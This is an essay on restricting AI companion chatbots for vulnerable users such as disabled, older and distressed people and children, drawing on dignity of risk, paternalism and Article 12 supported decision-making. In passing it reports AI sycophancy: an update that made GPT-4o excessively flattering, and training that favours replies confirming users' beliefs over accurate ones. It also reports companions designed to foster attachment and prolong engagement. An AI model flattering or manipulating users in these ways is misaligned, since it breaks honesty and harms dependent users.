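# Restricting AI companions for vulnerable users: autonomy and protection

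## What is being restricted, and for whom?

An AI companion is a chatbot, or a persona built on one, that a person uses for continuing friendship, emotional support or romance. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples, and some people use general assistants such as ChatGPT in the same way. Many companions have romantic or intimate features, which let them act as a partner, express love or take part in erotic conversation. Companies and governments have begun to limit these products, usually because some users are vulnerable, meaning more likely than most to come to harm. The groups most often named are children, people in mental distress, older people and disabled adults. For adults, though, such limits also take away a choice about private life, and disability-rights advocates have objected to this kind of protection for decades.

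### How a companion works

An AI companion is built around a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works. Training ends before the user arrives, and no conversation alters the model afterwards. The companion's name, age, gender and backstory are kept in a persona file, an ordinary text file that anyone with access can edit. Other software stores earlier conversation and facts about the user. Each time the user sends a message, this software combines the persona text, the recent conversation and some stored facts, and the model produces a reply from them. A good-morning greeting is produced the same way, except that a timer starts the process.

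An AI companion can consist of surprisingly little beyond a general-purpose model. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes Lita, a research companion that a small group used for about a month. Lita ran on a freely downloadable model that the researchers had not customised. The persona was a child of upper-primary-school age who answered in a sentence or two. The system kept the last 20 turns of conversation, up to 100 facts per user, and some notes on the user's habits and the character's own story. Apart from the model, everything specific to Lita would probably fit on a few pages.

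Commercial companions add an account and often a subscription, so the user reaches all of this through the company and on the company's terms.

A change to any one of these parts may make the companion seem like somebody else to the user. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) recounts that the company reversed the update within days and acknowledged that changes to a default personality can distress people. Memory matters too. One woman interviewed for *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) complained that her AI partner's memory relied mainly on a bank of limited capacity. She also said its "entire style has changed", which she blamed on contaminated new training data and adjustments to the model. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes an explanation that is still a hypothesis: users recognise a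 companion by certain distinctive features, and they experience an update as a loss when it disturbs several of them at once.

Some users think they can move a companion to another service. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found users who regarded the companion as separate from the company and its model, and who saved character descriptions and chat logs so they could carry it elsewhere. A man interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) tried this and recovered what he called "a xerox of a Xerox". The account that Fabes and colleagues give explains both experiences, since users can take the text with them but usually not the model.

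### Who uses them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that some companion apps have tens of millions of active users. It also cites a survey of 404 regular users, whose most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity, followed by passing time, reducing stress and seeking companionship. Respondents may be reluctant to admit loneliness, but on this evidence the typical user does not use companion apps because of distress.

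Data on dependence are much poorer. Dependence here means reliance that a person finds hard to reduce and that harms other parts of life, so heavy use alone does not count. The closest available figures are OpenAI's, reported by Bengio and colleagues. About 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment, and about 0.07% show signs consistent with an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. The smaller share is roughly 490,000 people, which implies about a million for the larger. However, attachment alone is not dependence, and ChatGPT is a general assistant. An app designed for romance could have a far higher share of users who show signs of attachment.

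The groups that restrictions single out include many users, or intended users, of AI companions. In *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, a winter 2026 forum in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, the advocacy group Common Sense Media put use among American teenagers at three quarters. The Columbia law professor Clare Huntington notes in *AI Companions and Family Law* that New York State's Office for the Aging was giving companions free of charge to older adults, whose access others want to restrict.

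### From a notice to a shutdown

Restrictions differ enormously in how much they take away. From the mildest to the most severe, they are:

1. Disclosure: the product displays a notice that the user is talking to a machine. California requires this by law.
2. Time reminders: after a set period the app suggests a break, which the user can ignore.
3. Detection of dependence: the company scans conversations or hours of use for signs of trouble, then responds with a message, a helpline number or a limit.
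4. Alerts to a carer: the company informs a parent, a relative or a support worker.
5. Removal of romantic features: the companion remains but no longer acts as a partner, as happened on Replika in 2023.
6. Exclusion of a group: people below some age, or with some condition, lose access. Character.AI first held users under 18 to two hours of conversation a day and later ended their open-ended chats altogether.
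7. Closure of the service: everybody loses the companion, as users in China did in a 2026 shutdown.

This order reflects how much of the companion each measure removes. Ranking the measures by loss of privacy would give a different order. An alert removes nothing, but an adult in supported housing might mind it more than losing the romantic features, because it reveals their love life to someone who controls much of their day.

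The mild measures also have weaknesses. Jonathan Zittrain and a Harvard colleague argue in the Issues in Science and Technology forum that disclosure leaves the user guessing which role the chatbot is playing, since one conversation can drift from tutor to friend to therapist. Detection produces mostly false alarms when few users are in trouble. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users who are in trouble and wrongly flags 1% of those who are not. If 0.15% of users are in trouble, then among a million users it flags about 1,350 people correctly and nearly 10,000 by mistake. If 5% are in trouble, more than four in five of the people it flags are flagged correctly. A company that does not know how common dependence is on its own app cannot tell how far to trust an alert, and neither can a carer who receives one.

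### What makes a user vulnerable

Restrictions usually name a category of people. *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) argues that listing "vulnerable populations" labels people and invites discrimination and overprotection without showing where the vulnerability comes from. It classifies vulnerability by source instead, and *Vulnerability* (Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds, 2013) gives the fullest version of this classification.

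Some vulnerability comes from personal traits. Everyone can suffer hunger, illness and isolation, but age, health and disability affect how much and how easily. Someone with dementia may not understand that a companion is a program, and one contributor to the forum argues that informed consent then loses its meaning.

A bereavement, a move to a new city or a long stay in hospital can also make a person vulnerable for a few months. A rule based on a diagnosis or a birth date will miss most of these people and will keep applying to others whose circumstances have improved.

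The companion itself is also a source of vulnerability. Rogers and colleagues, following the philosopher Robert Goodin, argue that a person is always vulnerable to somebody, with respect to some interest. A companion's user is vulnerable to the company that makes it. Huntington argues that attachment exposes people to exploitation, and that most of these companies exist to make money from relationships. Fabes and colleagues add that training favours agreeable models, because the human raters whose judgements steer its later stages quite often prefer a convincing reply that confirms the user's beliefs to an accurate one. Even a healthy adult with plenty of friends can be vulnerable in this sense. If the product is the source, the obvious remedy is to change it for everyone, which doesn't require deciding who belongs to a vulnerable group.

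Mackenzie and colleagues single out one kind of situational vulnerability, which they call "pathogenic", as especially troubling. It arises from abusive relationships, injustice, or protective measures that leave people worse off, and is distinguished by undermining autonomy or deepening a person's sense of powerlessness. Their main example of such a measure is an Australian policy from 2007. After an inquiry into child sexual abuse in remote Aboriginal communities of the Northern Territory, the federal government restricted how families there could spend welfare payments and suspended parts of the Racial Discrimination Act. The inquiry had stressed local agency, but the government left the communities out of the decisions. Rogers and colleagues judge that the policy exposed Aboriginal people to more legal sanction and more intrusion at home than other Australians faced, in many cases with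 little evidence that the gain for children justified it.

Another of their examples applies directly to AI companions. People with cognitive disabilities depend on carers, which exposes them to sexual abuse by those carers. If an automatic alert went to an abusive carer, it could reveal what the victim had been confiding and to which companion.

Under this concept, a restriction that hurts someone is not always wrong. Rogers and colleagues judged the Australian policy by whether it gave enough protection to justify the new burdens it imposed, and restrictions on AI companions must be judged the same way. They also require that whoever intervenes involve the people concerned as far as possible and aim to restore their agency.

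### Autonomy and paternalism

Bengio and colleagues define autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, meaning the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. Both sides of the argument over companions can appeal to this definition. Supporters of restrictions can argue that manipulation prevents users' values from being their own, while opponents can argue that a ban prevents users from acting on their values.

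John Stuart Mill made the classic case against interference in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". Society may still reason, persuade and plead. Mill excluded children from this principle, so a restriction on minors is easier to justify, although it still has to do them more good than harm.

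Paternalism is interference with a person's choice for that person's own good. It can be soft or hard, and an example from Mill's *On Liberty* shows the difference. A man is about to cross a bridge that a passer-by knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill writes that the passer-by may grab him, since the man does not want to fall into the river. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) explains that a soft paternalist will hold the man only long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe and is choosing freely. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist will let him. A hard paternalist will sometimes hold him back even then.

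*Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (Arneson, 2005) summarises the American philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of voluntary choice. On this account, coercion, factual mistakes that matter to the decision, faulty reasoning, haste and emotional states that prevent clear thought all make a choice less voluntary. A choice need only be voluntary enough, and the standard rises with the size and permanence of the harm at risk.

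Someone who believes that a human being types the companion's replies is like the man in Mill's example who doesn't know that the bridge he is about to cross is unsafe. A notice corrects the mistake, and soft paternalism then offers no further reason to intervene. Only hard paternalism supports taking the companion away for the sake of someone who understands the product, has thought it over and wants to keep using it. Other users know that the companion is software but believe that it misses them overnight. Fabes and colleagues think users can be right that a companion adapts to them but wrong about what the adaptation amounts to. If that mistake matters to their decision to use the companion, soft paternalism applies to many users, though its first remedy is still explanation. Mill's exception is wider, because he also allowed force against a person in a state of "excitement or absorption"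 that prevents reflection, which a regulator could interpret broadly enough to include anyone in love.

A law that bans romantic features in AI companions applies to companies, but it can still be paternalistic toward users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this impure paternalism. A ban on making cigarettes, for example, restricts manufacturers for the good of smokers who, if informed, have consented to the risk. A ban on romantic features works the same way unless the company has deceived its users. In that case, their consent is not valid, and the law protects them from the company.

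Arneson rejects the idea that hard paternalism is always wrong. A seat-belt rule and a theocracy both override people's choices, but to very different degrees. He argues that refusing to interfere is fanaticism when the good at stake is enormous and the loss of self-determination is slight. This is persuasive for small measures, but much less so for taking an AI partner away from a competent adult, because the loss of self-determination is substantial.

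Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that existing vulnerabilities drive heavier use of AI. An isolated person may use a companion more, become dependent more easily, and have fewer people to turn to if it disappears. One participant in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) admitted to being emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, then described the shock of August 2025, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and the older models vanished. Another described a companion "being ripped out of my arms". A handful of interviews cannot establish how common this is. But where it is true, the people most exposed to dependence also have the most to lose, and however vulnerability is defined, a restriction that ends the dependence by removing the companion falls hardest on them.

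## What does "dignity of risk" mean, and does it apply to chatbots?

Dignity of risk is the claim that treating someone as a full person includes letting that person take ordinary risks. Many disabled people invoke it to object to protection that leaves them worse off, a problem they knew about long before chatbots existed. Robert Perske named the idea in his 1972 paper *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, whose title uses the standard term of the time, which is now offensive. Perske directed an association for people with intellectual disabilities in Omaha, Nebraska, and wrote the paper after a study tour of Sweden and Denmark.

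### What Perske saw

Many Americans with intellectual disabilities then lived in institutions, where staff arranged daily life so that little could go wrong. Perske tells of Billy, a ten-year-old who wandered away from one institution in freezing weather and got lost in the woods. The institution called back its off-duty staff to search. Two teenage residents, Ray and Elmer, asked whether they could help, waited while the request went up the hierarchy, and then found him. Another 75 teenagers with similar disabilities lived there, and Perske thought they could have started searching before the staff did if the staff had been used to trusting them.

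Some services in Scandinavia were reintroducing ordinary danger. Young people in Stockholm could join social clubs alongside college students, but to become full members they first had to learn to cross the city to the clubroom alone. Club leaders would take a group to an unfamiliar district and let everyone find their own way home. In the Örebro district, a 19-year-old man with Down's syndrome operated a punch press that could have crushed his hand. Deaf men with intellectual disabilities ran heavy lathes at a workshop nearby. They could not hear when a machine was about to break, so the foreman taught them to watch for it.

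Two workers on an assembly line there, Bö and Marie, were in love and planning, with professional help, to live together. Perske treats their romance as the same kind of risk as the punch press. Close relationships can fail and hurt people, and some institutions prevented that hurt by keeping men and women apart, sometimes for life.

These are a visitor's anecdotes. Perske gives no injury figures for the workshops, and says only that the workers mostly lived up to their foremen's expectation that they would be safe. Perske still wanted supervision, and repeatedly wrote of a "fair and prudent" share of risk, in proportion to what the person can do. Perske also assumed that sex could hardly matter much to Bö and Marie because both had spastic paralysis, which is the sort of guess about disabled people that he attacks in the rest of the paper.

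The tour covered early results of normalisation, a larger movement that held that disabled people should have the same patterns of daily life as everyone else. Denmark passed a law in this spirit in 1959 and Sweden in 1968. Bengt Nirje, who ran a Swedish association for children with intellectual disabilities and founded the Stockholm clubs, promoted the principle abroad. The Therapeutic Care Journal's *'The Normalization Principle and its Human Management Implications' by Bengt Nirje* recounts how American colleagues invited him to contribute to a volume published in January 1969 for a presidential committee. *A contribution to the history of Normalization*, by the volume's co-editor, Wolfensberger, includes an appendix on the reservations of some of the book's contributors.

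Perske applied normalisation to safety. Some local governments demanded an outside fire escape and special wiring before a small group of disabled people could live in an ordinary two-storey house, but required neither when a professional moved a family of the same size into the same house.

### How care services took it up

The Institute on Community Integration's *40 Big Ideas* lists the right to be in risky situations as one of the foundations of person-centred planning, in which support starts from what the person wants in life. Foundas (2025), in *Dignity of risk in residential aged care*, applies the idea to services for older people and gives a composite case. George, a care-home resident in his eighties, has severe trouble swallowing but insists on taking his tablets whole. A speech pathologist wants them crushed because he could choke to death. His doctor assesses his mental capacity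 and finds that he understands the danger and can weigh it. After a meeting with his daughters and the staff, George signs an agreement accepting the risk.

Australia has since written the idea into law. The Australian Government's *A new rights-based Aged Care Act* (2025) sets out the rights that older people in publicly funded care have held since 1 November 2025. They include a right to "take personal risks", which the Act expressly extends to intimate and sexual relationships, and a right to be free from exploitation, neglect and coercion. A care home that cut a resident off from an AI partner would have to consider both rights. But the duty to respect them falls on care providers, so they would give the resident little help against the company that runs the app.

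People are more timid about risk in practice. In interviews Foundas describes, policy makers and guardians all agreed that risk is an important part of human life, but all then saw it mainly as a danger. *Organisational considerations*, from the Australian aged-care research centre ARIIA, notes that some providers refuse a risk because making it safe would take too long or cost too much.

Intimacy seems to make staff especially nervous. Race (2023), in *What are the Experiences of People with Learning Disabilities*, brought together three people with learning disabilities and three support workers to discuss relationships, then interviewed each of them. Both groups lacked guidance and felt vulnerable, which usually led to avoiding the subject or restricting the disabled person. Six people can't show how common this is, but support workers who dread discussing a client's romantic relationship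 with a person may well dread discussing one with a chatbot at least as much.

### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the argument for dignity of risk runs:

1. Adults in general may take risks with their bodies, their money and their feelings.
2. People need some risk in order to learn, to form relationships and to respect themselves.
3. Denying people risks that others may take marks them as lesser.
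4. So a restriction on a disabled, older or distressed adult needs a justification that would also hold for anyone else in the same position.

Premise 1 is true only within limits, since the law also stops ordinary adults from driving without a seat belt or buying certain drugs. The factory workers whom Perske admired ran the risks that were normal in Scandinavian industry, and he asked for no more danger than that. Dignity of risk is therefore an argument for giving disabled adults the same freedom as other adults, and it offers little guidance on how much freedom that should be. If a government removed romantic features from every AI companion for every user, opponents would need something like Mill's general case against paternalism.

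Premise 2 combines two claims. The first is that some good things cannot be had without risk. Courting someone involves the chance of refusal, and people do not learn to find their way if a lift home is guaranteed. The second is that danger itself does people good, and the punch press is a counterexample. The young man benefited from having a real job, and a guard that protected his hand and let him keep the job would have taken nothing from him. Foundas associates risk-taking in old age with benefits including social contact, hope and self-esteem, but these plausibly come from walking unaided or going out, not from the chance of a fall. So the premise supports allowing a risk only where it is inseparable from something the person values.

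The best recent evidence on premise 3 comes from *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, in which Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 45 older people with cognitive impairment who used chatbots and similar systems, mostly for health and in 12 cases for companionship. They interviewed 31 of them and relied on doctors and relatives for the other 14. Many of the systems had protective features. One man could not change the time of a reminder without a second person's face scan, and other systems cut conversations short or told users to do something else. Doctors and relatives tended to value these features, but almost all of the 22 people with mild impairment had trouble with them. One man, whose chatbot kept referring him to his family about decisions he could make himself, objected, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity."

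Others in the study took no offence. One man, whose doctor considered him "quite addicted to the internet", had followed the doctor's advice to switch to a chatbot that limits conversation, and he laughed that the robot pushed him away. Another said that restrictions that would once have made him angry suited him now that his mind was slowing down. People with severe impairment hardly seemed to object, but Meng and colleagues warn against taking this for consent. Some may have lost the ability to notice or contest a restriction, while others may have adapted, or had carers who dealt with the awkward steps for them. Premise 3 therefore holds best for limits that other people impose on someone who can manage without them, though a person's failure to object doesn't refute the premise.

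Under this conclusion, the same reasons for restricting a companion must apply to everybody, although they may still lead to different treatment. A dementia diagnosis is a poor reason to take a companion away, because many people with early dementia understand well what a chatbot is. Stepping in is justified when any user thinks a man is typing the replies and is about to send him their savings.

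Some people face more danger than others from the same thing, as the deaf lathe workers did. Their foreman responded with training, and they kept their jobs. Supported decision-making is a similar adjustment, which helps people understand a decision and make it themselves. The premises support a presumption in favour of such adjustments, which a strong enough reason can overcome.

### Objections

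A short-staffed care home could use dignity of risk as an excuse to leave residents alone, and describe an unattended fall as the resident's choice. Mondaq's *Dignity of risk vs negligence* explains that Australian providers still have a legal duty to protect residents from reasonably foreseeable harm. George's case suggests a practical test, because respecting someone's choice takes work and neglect doesn't. Respecting his wishes took a capacity assessment, a meeting and a written agreement, and staff still had to be there when he swallowed. By this test, a relative who says "it's his choice" about a man's AI girlfriend, but never asks what it costs or how he feels after talking to it, isn't practising dignity of risk.

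Some harms are permanent. Ibrahim, Holmes and colleagues (2019), in *Managing risk for aging patients*, accept that honouring a resident's choices may lead to serious injury or death. Premise 2 can't justify the risk of death, because nobody learns from a fatal accident. But George wants control over how he lives, not personal growth, and the case for giving him that control depends on his understanding what could happen. Feinberg's rising standard of voluntariness suits this kind of case better than anything in Perske's paper.

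People who praise a risk may also not be the ones who bear it. Perske admired Sweden's spiral staircases, where a wrong step could maim or kill, but he was a visitor from Omaha. In George's case, the staff bear some of the risk, since they watch him nearly choke and dread being on duty when he chokes. Foundas concludes that the resident's view should not always prevail. But people who forbid a risk seldom live with the consequences of forbidding it either. A daughter who deletes her father's AI companion, for example, is not the one who spends the evening alone in his flat. The objection is a good reason to ask the person concerned, and to be suspicious when a company invokes dignity of risk to defend its own product.

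The objection that "reasonable risk" is vague is harder to answer. A cautious manager and a bold one could both accept Perske's "fair and prudent" share of risk, or Foundas's standard that a resident should be "safe enough", and still make opposite decisions. Foundas admits that providers have struggled to apply the idea.

Negotiation can sometimes resolve a disagreement about risk. A resident with swallowing problems, for example, might accept thickened drinks if staff make an exception for tea, the one drink the resident enjoys. It also helps to compare residents with people of the same age living in their own homes, who freely do things that care homes often refuse residents. Neither method sets a threshold for acceptable risk, and comparison works only if society already permits a similar risk.

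### A romance, a casino and an app

AI companions have at least two near relatives among permitted risks: a human romance that may go badly, and gambling.

| | Risky human romance | Gambling | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk? | The two people involved | The operator, which sets the odds | The company, which designs the product, together with the user |
| Who profits? | Usually nobody, unless one partner exploits the other | The operator, from customers' losses | The company, from subscriptions or purchases |
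| Can the person learn from it? | Yes, from refusals, quarrels and endings | A little, but knowing the odds doesn't improve them | To some extent, though the companion rarely objects to anything |
| Can the person reverse it? | Often, but not after serious violence | The gambler can stop, but the money has gone | The user can stop, but cannot take back money or secrets |

Research in Practice's *Artificial care and companionship*, a briefing for English social workers, describes companions as programmed to encourage attachment and prolong engagement. Where this is true, the company has deliberately added a risk, whereas a human partner who manipulates was not designed to do so. Under premise 2, this added risk should be treated differently from the risks inherent in having an AI partner. One inherent risk is loving something that cannot love back, and an adult may decide that the relationship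 is worth it. But a feature that makes leaving harder can be removed without taking away the companion, much like putting a guard on the punch press.

Profit matters most where a company earns from the harm itself. The Swedish factory made money from the young man's work and would have gained nothing if he had injured his hand, whereas a casino's income is its customers' losses. Companion companies fall in between, depending on how they charge. A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns the same from someone who chats for ten minutes a day as from someone who cannot stop, although it still wants both to renew. A company that sells in-app purchases earns more as users become more attached. Figueroa (2026) mentions a woman who discovered that her husband had spent $10,000 this way on a virtual girlfriend. The full title of Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial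 Intimacy*, calls for a move from "locks and blocks" to "relational accountability". The profit motive supports a similar move, in which regulators place duties on the seller before restricting the user.

Yet dignity of risk can apply to a product even when a company profits from it. *Understanding Dignity of Risk in Aged Care and Disability Support*, from the training company etrainu, teaches care workers that they have to support a client called Steven's right to gamble, even though he may regret it. Casinos set the odds so that customers lose on average. If Steven also used Replika, a support worker who accepted his gambling but blocked the app would need to explain why the app was worse.

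Steven may learn less from the app than from a human partner. Getting lost in Stockholm gave the club members immediate and honest feedback, while Research in Practice describes companions as compliant and says they tend to give users the answers they want to hear. A shy person may still learn to put feelings into words, or find out what kind of relationship would suit them. If Steven learns nothing, one argument for companions is weaker, but that isn't a reason to take them away. Nobody asks other adults what they learn from romance novels or television, and asking only disabled adults would be the double standard that premise 3 rules out.

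Leaving a companion is usually easier than leaving a spouse, at least in practical terms, because the user only has to delete an account, and a user who pays a small fixed fee has little money at stake. But the worst outcomes can't be reversed. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after becoming attached to a Character.AI persona, and the resulting lawsuit alleges that the product neither offered him crisis resources nor alerted his parents. Premise 1 doesn't cover him because he was a child, but adults in despair use these products too. Crisis safeguards for every user are comparable to the guard on the press, since they remove very little that anyone values in a companion. The company can also end the relationship against the user's will, as a human partner can, but a shutdown ends every user's relationship at once. Figueroa mentions a group of women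 who suffered psychological distress when a "boyfriend app" closed abruptly.

The equality claim therefore applies fully to chatbots. If other adults may have an AI partner, having a diagnosis, living in a care home or being 70 or older is not enough reason to forbid someone one. The claim about growth applies only weakly. The argument does not justify hazards that a company adds for its own benefit, because it concerns the user's dignity. Strict design rules that apply to every customer are compatible with Perske's argument.

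Tanis and Lewis (2020) took a similar position on AI in general in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of Risk*. They found that many people with cognitive disabilities, and their carers, respond to the dangers of AI by avoiding it, for instance by refusing to use online job applications, and so lose its benefits. They proposed an independent body to audit companies' data practices and certify the good ones, as LEED does for green buildings. Users could then rely on the certificate without understanding the technical details. A similar scheme could cover AI companions, checking how an app charges users and what it does when they try to leave.

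### What disability organisations say

It is hard to find a position specifically on AI companions from any major disability organisation. Their statements on AI mostly concern other things. The Arc New York, which works with people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, lists dependence among the risks of AI, along with privacy, bias and accessibility. The American Foundation for the Blind warns against overreliance on AI where mistakes are dangerous, as in transport safety or the visual interpretation of medical information. Special Olympics has campaigned against what it calls "automated ableism". Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate* (2026) quotes a Special Olympics athlete, Nyasha Derera of Zimbabwe, on how chatbots' statistics might affect the way people see those with intellectual disabilities. These organisations' silence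 on AI companions is not evidence that their members support or oppose restrictions.

The most specific guidance is *AI Companions*, from Pennsylvania's Office of Developmental Programs. It warns that people with intellectual disabilities or autism may trust a companion too much, miss its errors, become dependent on it or lose interest in other people. It suggests that families and carers use the companion together with the person, talk about what it can't do, teach the person to set time limits with the device's own controls, and use it to find interests that could lead to friendships offline. It does not recommend a ban, and Perske would probably have recognised the approach. The title addresses disabled people as well as their carers, but nearly all the practical advice is for the carers.

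Disabled people's own views on this are found mostly in individual interviews. The man in the study by Meng and colleagues who needed a second face to change his reminder found so much care suffocating. He said he wanted to be "like a normal person, able to simply chat with AI".

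## What would supported decision-making look like for someone with an AI partner?

A disabled adult who is free to have an AI partner may still want help with the decision, because the charges recur, the terms of service are long, and it is easy to misunderstand what the partner is. Supported decision-making means helping someone understand, reach and communicate a decision that remains their own. Under substitute decision-making, a guardian, court or carer decides instead. The main legal argument for support comes from Article 12 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities.

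### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, explains in *General comment No. 1 (2014)* that legal capacity includes both the standing to hold rights and the power to act on them with legal effect, for instance by making or ending a contract. Mental capacity is a person's skill at making decisions, which varies between people and with circumstances. The Committee holds that a lack of mental capacity never justifies taking away legal capacity. This applies to a companion subscription because it is a contract.

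For adults, the Committee replaces "best interests" with the person's "will and preferences". If nobody can find out what the person wants, even after significant efforts, supporters must follow the "best interpretation" of their will and preferences. Suppose a man with advanced dementia no longer speaks, and staff at his care home are deciding whether to keep his companion app running. Under a best-interests standard, they would ask whether the app does him good, but under the Committee's standard they would look for signs of what he wants, such as whether he turns towards the voice or pushes the tablet away, and what kind of company he used to enjoy.

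Children are treated differently because the treaty makes their best interests a primary consideration. Article 12 does not protect AI partners as such. The Committee accepts that a state may limit legal capacity on grounds that apply to everybody, such as bankruptcy. By the same reasoning, a rule that covered every user of an AI companion would not deny anyone legal capacity because of a disability.

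### Three grounds for taking a decision away

In most of the national reports it had examined, the Committee found that the law removed people's right to decide on one of three grounds. Each could easily arise with an AI companion:

- Status: a diagnosis is enough. A housing provider blocks companion apps for every resident with Down's syndrome.
- Outcome: other people think the decision will turn out badly. A woman turns down a date with a neighbour because she is "seeing" a chatbot, and her brother takes this as proof that she can't make such decisions.
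- Functional: the person's decision-making skills seem too weak. A psychologist asks a man what the app is and whether he can afford it, and he loses his account because of his answers.

The functional ground is the hardest to dismiss because it concerns one person and one decision. The Committee still rejects it, partly because assessors apply it in a discriminatory way to disabled people. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, for example, which the courts have applied to internet use and relationships, an assessor needs evidence of an impairment as well as a failed test to find that someone lacks capacity. Nobody tests a non-disabled man who has fallen in love with a Replika persona, although he might not be able to explain how it remembers him.

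The Committee's second reason, that nobody can accurately assess the inner workings of another mind, is less convincing. If an assessor asks a user who writes the companion's messages and the user answers "a man in Leeds", the assessor has learned something important about the user's understanding without seeing into their mind. In *A Civic Republican Analysis of Mental Capacity Law*, O'Shea criticises tests that rely on a diagnosis instead of on how the person makes decisions. A law could take a position between the Committee's and the English one by dropping the diagnosis requirement but keeping the test of decision-making, which would then apply to anybody.

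### How much should a supporter say?

The Committee mentions several forms of support, including trusted people the person chooses, peer support, advocates, help with communication, and information from banks in a format customers can understand. It is less clear how far supporters may bring in their own opinions.

The philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis think a supporter should reason and communicate for the person without adding any ideas of their own about what is good. They call this a "mental prosthesis" and compare it to a prosthetic limb, which does some of the work of a missing arm or leg without taking over. Supporters do risk taking over. Kristina Chew, whose autistic son Charlie speaks very little, has written of the temptation to replace autistic people's voices with one's own.

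McCarthy and Howard, in *Supported Decision-Making*, offer a collaborative account instead. Everyone works out what they want partly by talking to others, they argue, and people often trust a supporter because of that supporter's judgement and affection. They prefer to compare the supporter to an octopus's arm, which explores with some discretion while the animal stays in charge. Supporters may have opinions, but they must not have the power to commit the person to something unconnected with the person's own outlook. McCarthy and Howard call this non-domination, and it comes with conditions:

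- The supporter must be able to justify the decision publicly in terms of what the person cares about.
- The person must have a chance to contest both the decision and the supporter's role, and must not be contesting it.
- The person must have regular opportunities to confirm that this is still the right supporter.
- The person may reject a supporter without giving a reason.

They wrote with medical decisions in mind. Their example of what to avoid is *Doe v. District of Columbia* (2007), in which a US appeals court held that doctors and officials did not have to follow the known wishes of patients who had never had mental capacity. The plaintiffs had expressed clear wishes about the surgery.

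A prosthetic supporter would read the app's terms aloud, add up the payments and keep quiet about whether an AI boyfriend is a good idea. A collaborative supporter could say that the boyfriend sounds too good to be true. Collaborative support is closer to how other adults choose a partner, since most of them hear what their friends think. However, many supporters will find an AI romance ridiculous or sad, and their opinions carry extra weight if they also help with the person's bills and medication. The collaborative approach therefore depends on safeguards. A supporter who wants the app gone must argue from something the person values, such as a holiday they are saving for, and an advocate or friend must be able to challenge the argument.

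### What happens in practice

*Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making in the lives of adults* (Casey, Trayer and colleagues, 2023), a review of 81 papers, reports that adults with intellectual disabilities generally want to make their own decisions and to have help with them. In one study, on a training programme about financial abuse, people agreed that they needed some help with money but wanted the final say over how much.

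People who help someone make a decision often steer it too. Casey and colleagues describe support workers who offered a choice while already carrying out one of the options. Families tended to redirect a relative whose choice they thought unsuitable, because they believed they knew the person best. Support workers tried harder to stay neutral, but were caught between clients and disapproving relatives. Families could also be the person's strongest advocates. In an Irish survey, people who lived at home had more opportunities to make decisions than people in residential care.

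Supported decision-making is particularly weak for sexual decisions. In eleven of the papers, people said they were often not allowed to make decisions about their sexual health. In one survey, parents and staff said they used supported decision-making for contraception, yet the person concerned rarely had the final say. So a care plan that promises "support" with an AI relationship is little evidence that the person will get to decide. The review is also limited, since 69 of its 81 papers were purely qualitative and only 11 dealt with supported decision-making by name. The papers show how people experience support, but not whether supported decisions turn out better than decisions made for them by others.

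Harding (2021) interviewed 15 intellectually disabled adults in England and Wales for *He got down on one knee*, and ten of them talked at length about serious relationships. A carer had told one woman, Julie, that she couldn't kiss her boyfriend at their day centre. Colin saw his girlfriend only at a day centre because funding cuts had ended his evening support. Harding points out that people who can meet only in care settings, where the rules forbid intimacy, are in effect barred from physical affection. James asked his parents whether people with his disability were allowed to marry. He and his fiancée, Amanda, had moved in together with help from both families, and they were planning their wedding.

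A chatbot is available at nine in the evening without a support worker, which could make it appealing to someone in Colin's position. Anyone helping him decide about an AI partner would also have to ask whether he could get his evenings back. Harding and Tascioglu (2020) argue in *'That's a bit of a minefield!'* that purely protective responses to intimate life can make the problem worse. Blocking the app while leaving his evenings empty would be one such response.

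The same project also included 25 care professionals. *Supported Decision-Making from Theory to Practice* (Harding and Taşcıoğlu, 2018) found plenty of skilled help with choosing food, clothes and activities, but much less with complicated financial, medical and legal decisions, which staff referred to managers. One care manager admitted that she wouldn't know how to make a will. An AI partner involves both kinds of decision. Staff may be good at helping someone decide whether to chat tonight, but unsure how to help with the subscription, which is a contract, or with the possibility that the company stores sexual conversations.

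### Hard cases

A supporter can end up making the decisions. The Committee calls this undue influence and lists its signs as fear, aggression, threats, deception and manipulation. It requires safeguards, but they must respect the right to "take risks and make mistakes".

Support can be hard to tell from manipulation. Harding and Taşcıoğlu describe a man with a brain injury who wanted to keep clean but always put off his shower when staff suggested one. So staff waited near the bathroom and asked him as he passed whether he would like green or blue shower gel. He said "blue" and went in. Harding and Taşcıoğlu accept that this looks like manipulation, but judge it compatible with Article 12 because it served his own wishes. A carer might similarly suggest a film every evening, just when a client usually opens his companion app. This is support if the client has said he wants to cut down, but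 manipulation if only the carer wants him to, however kind the motive.

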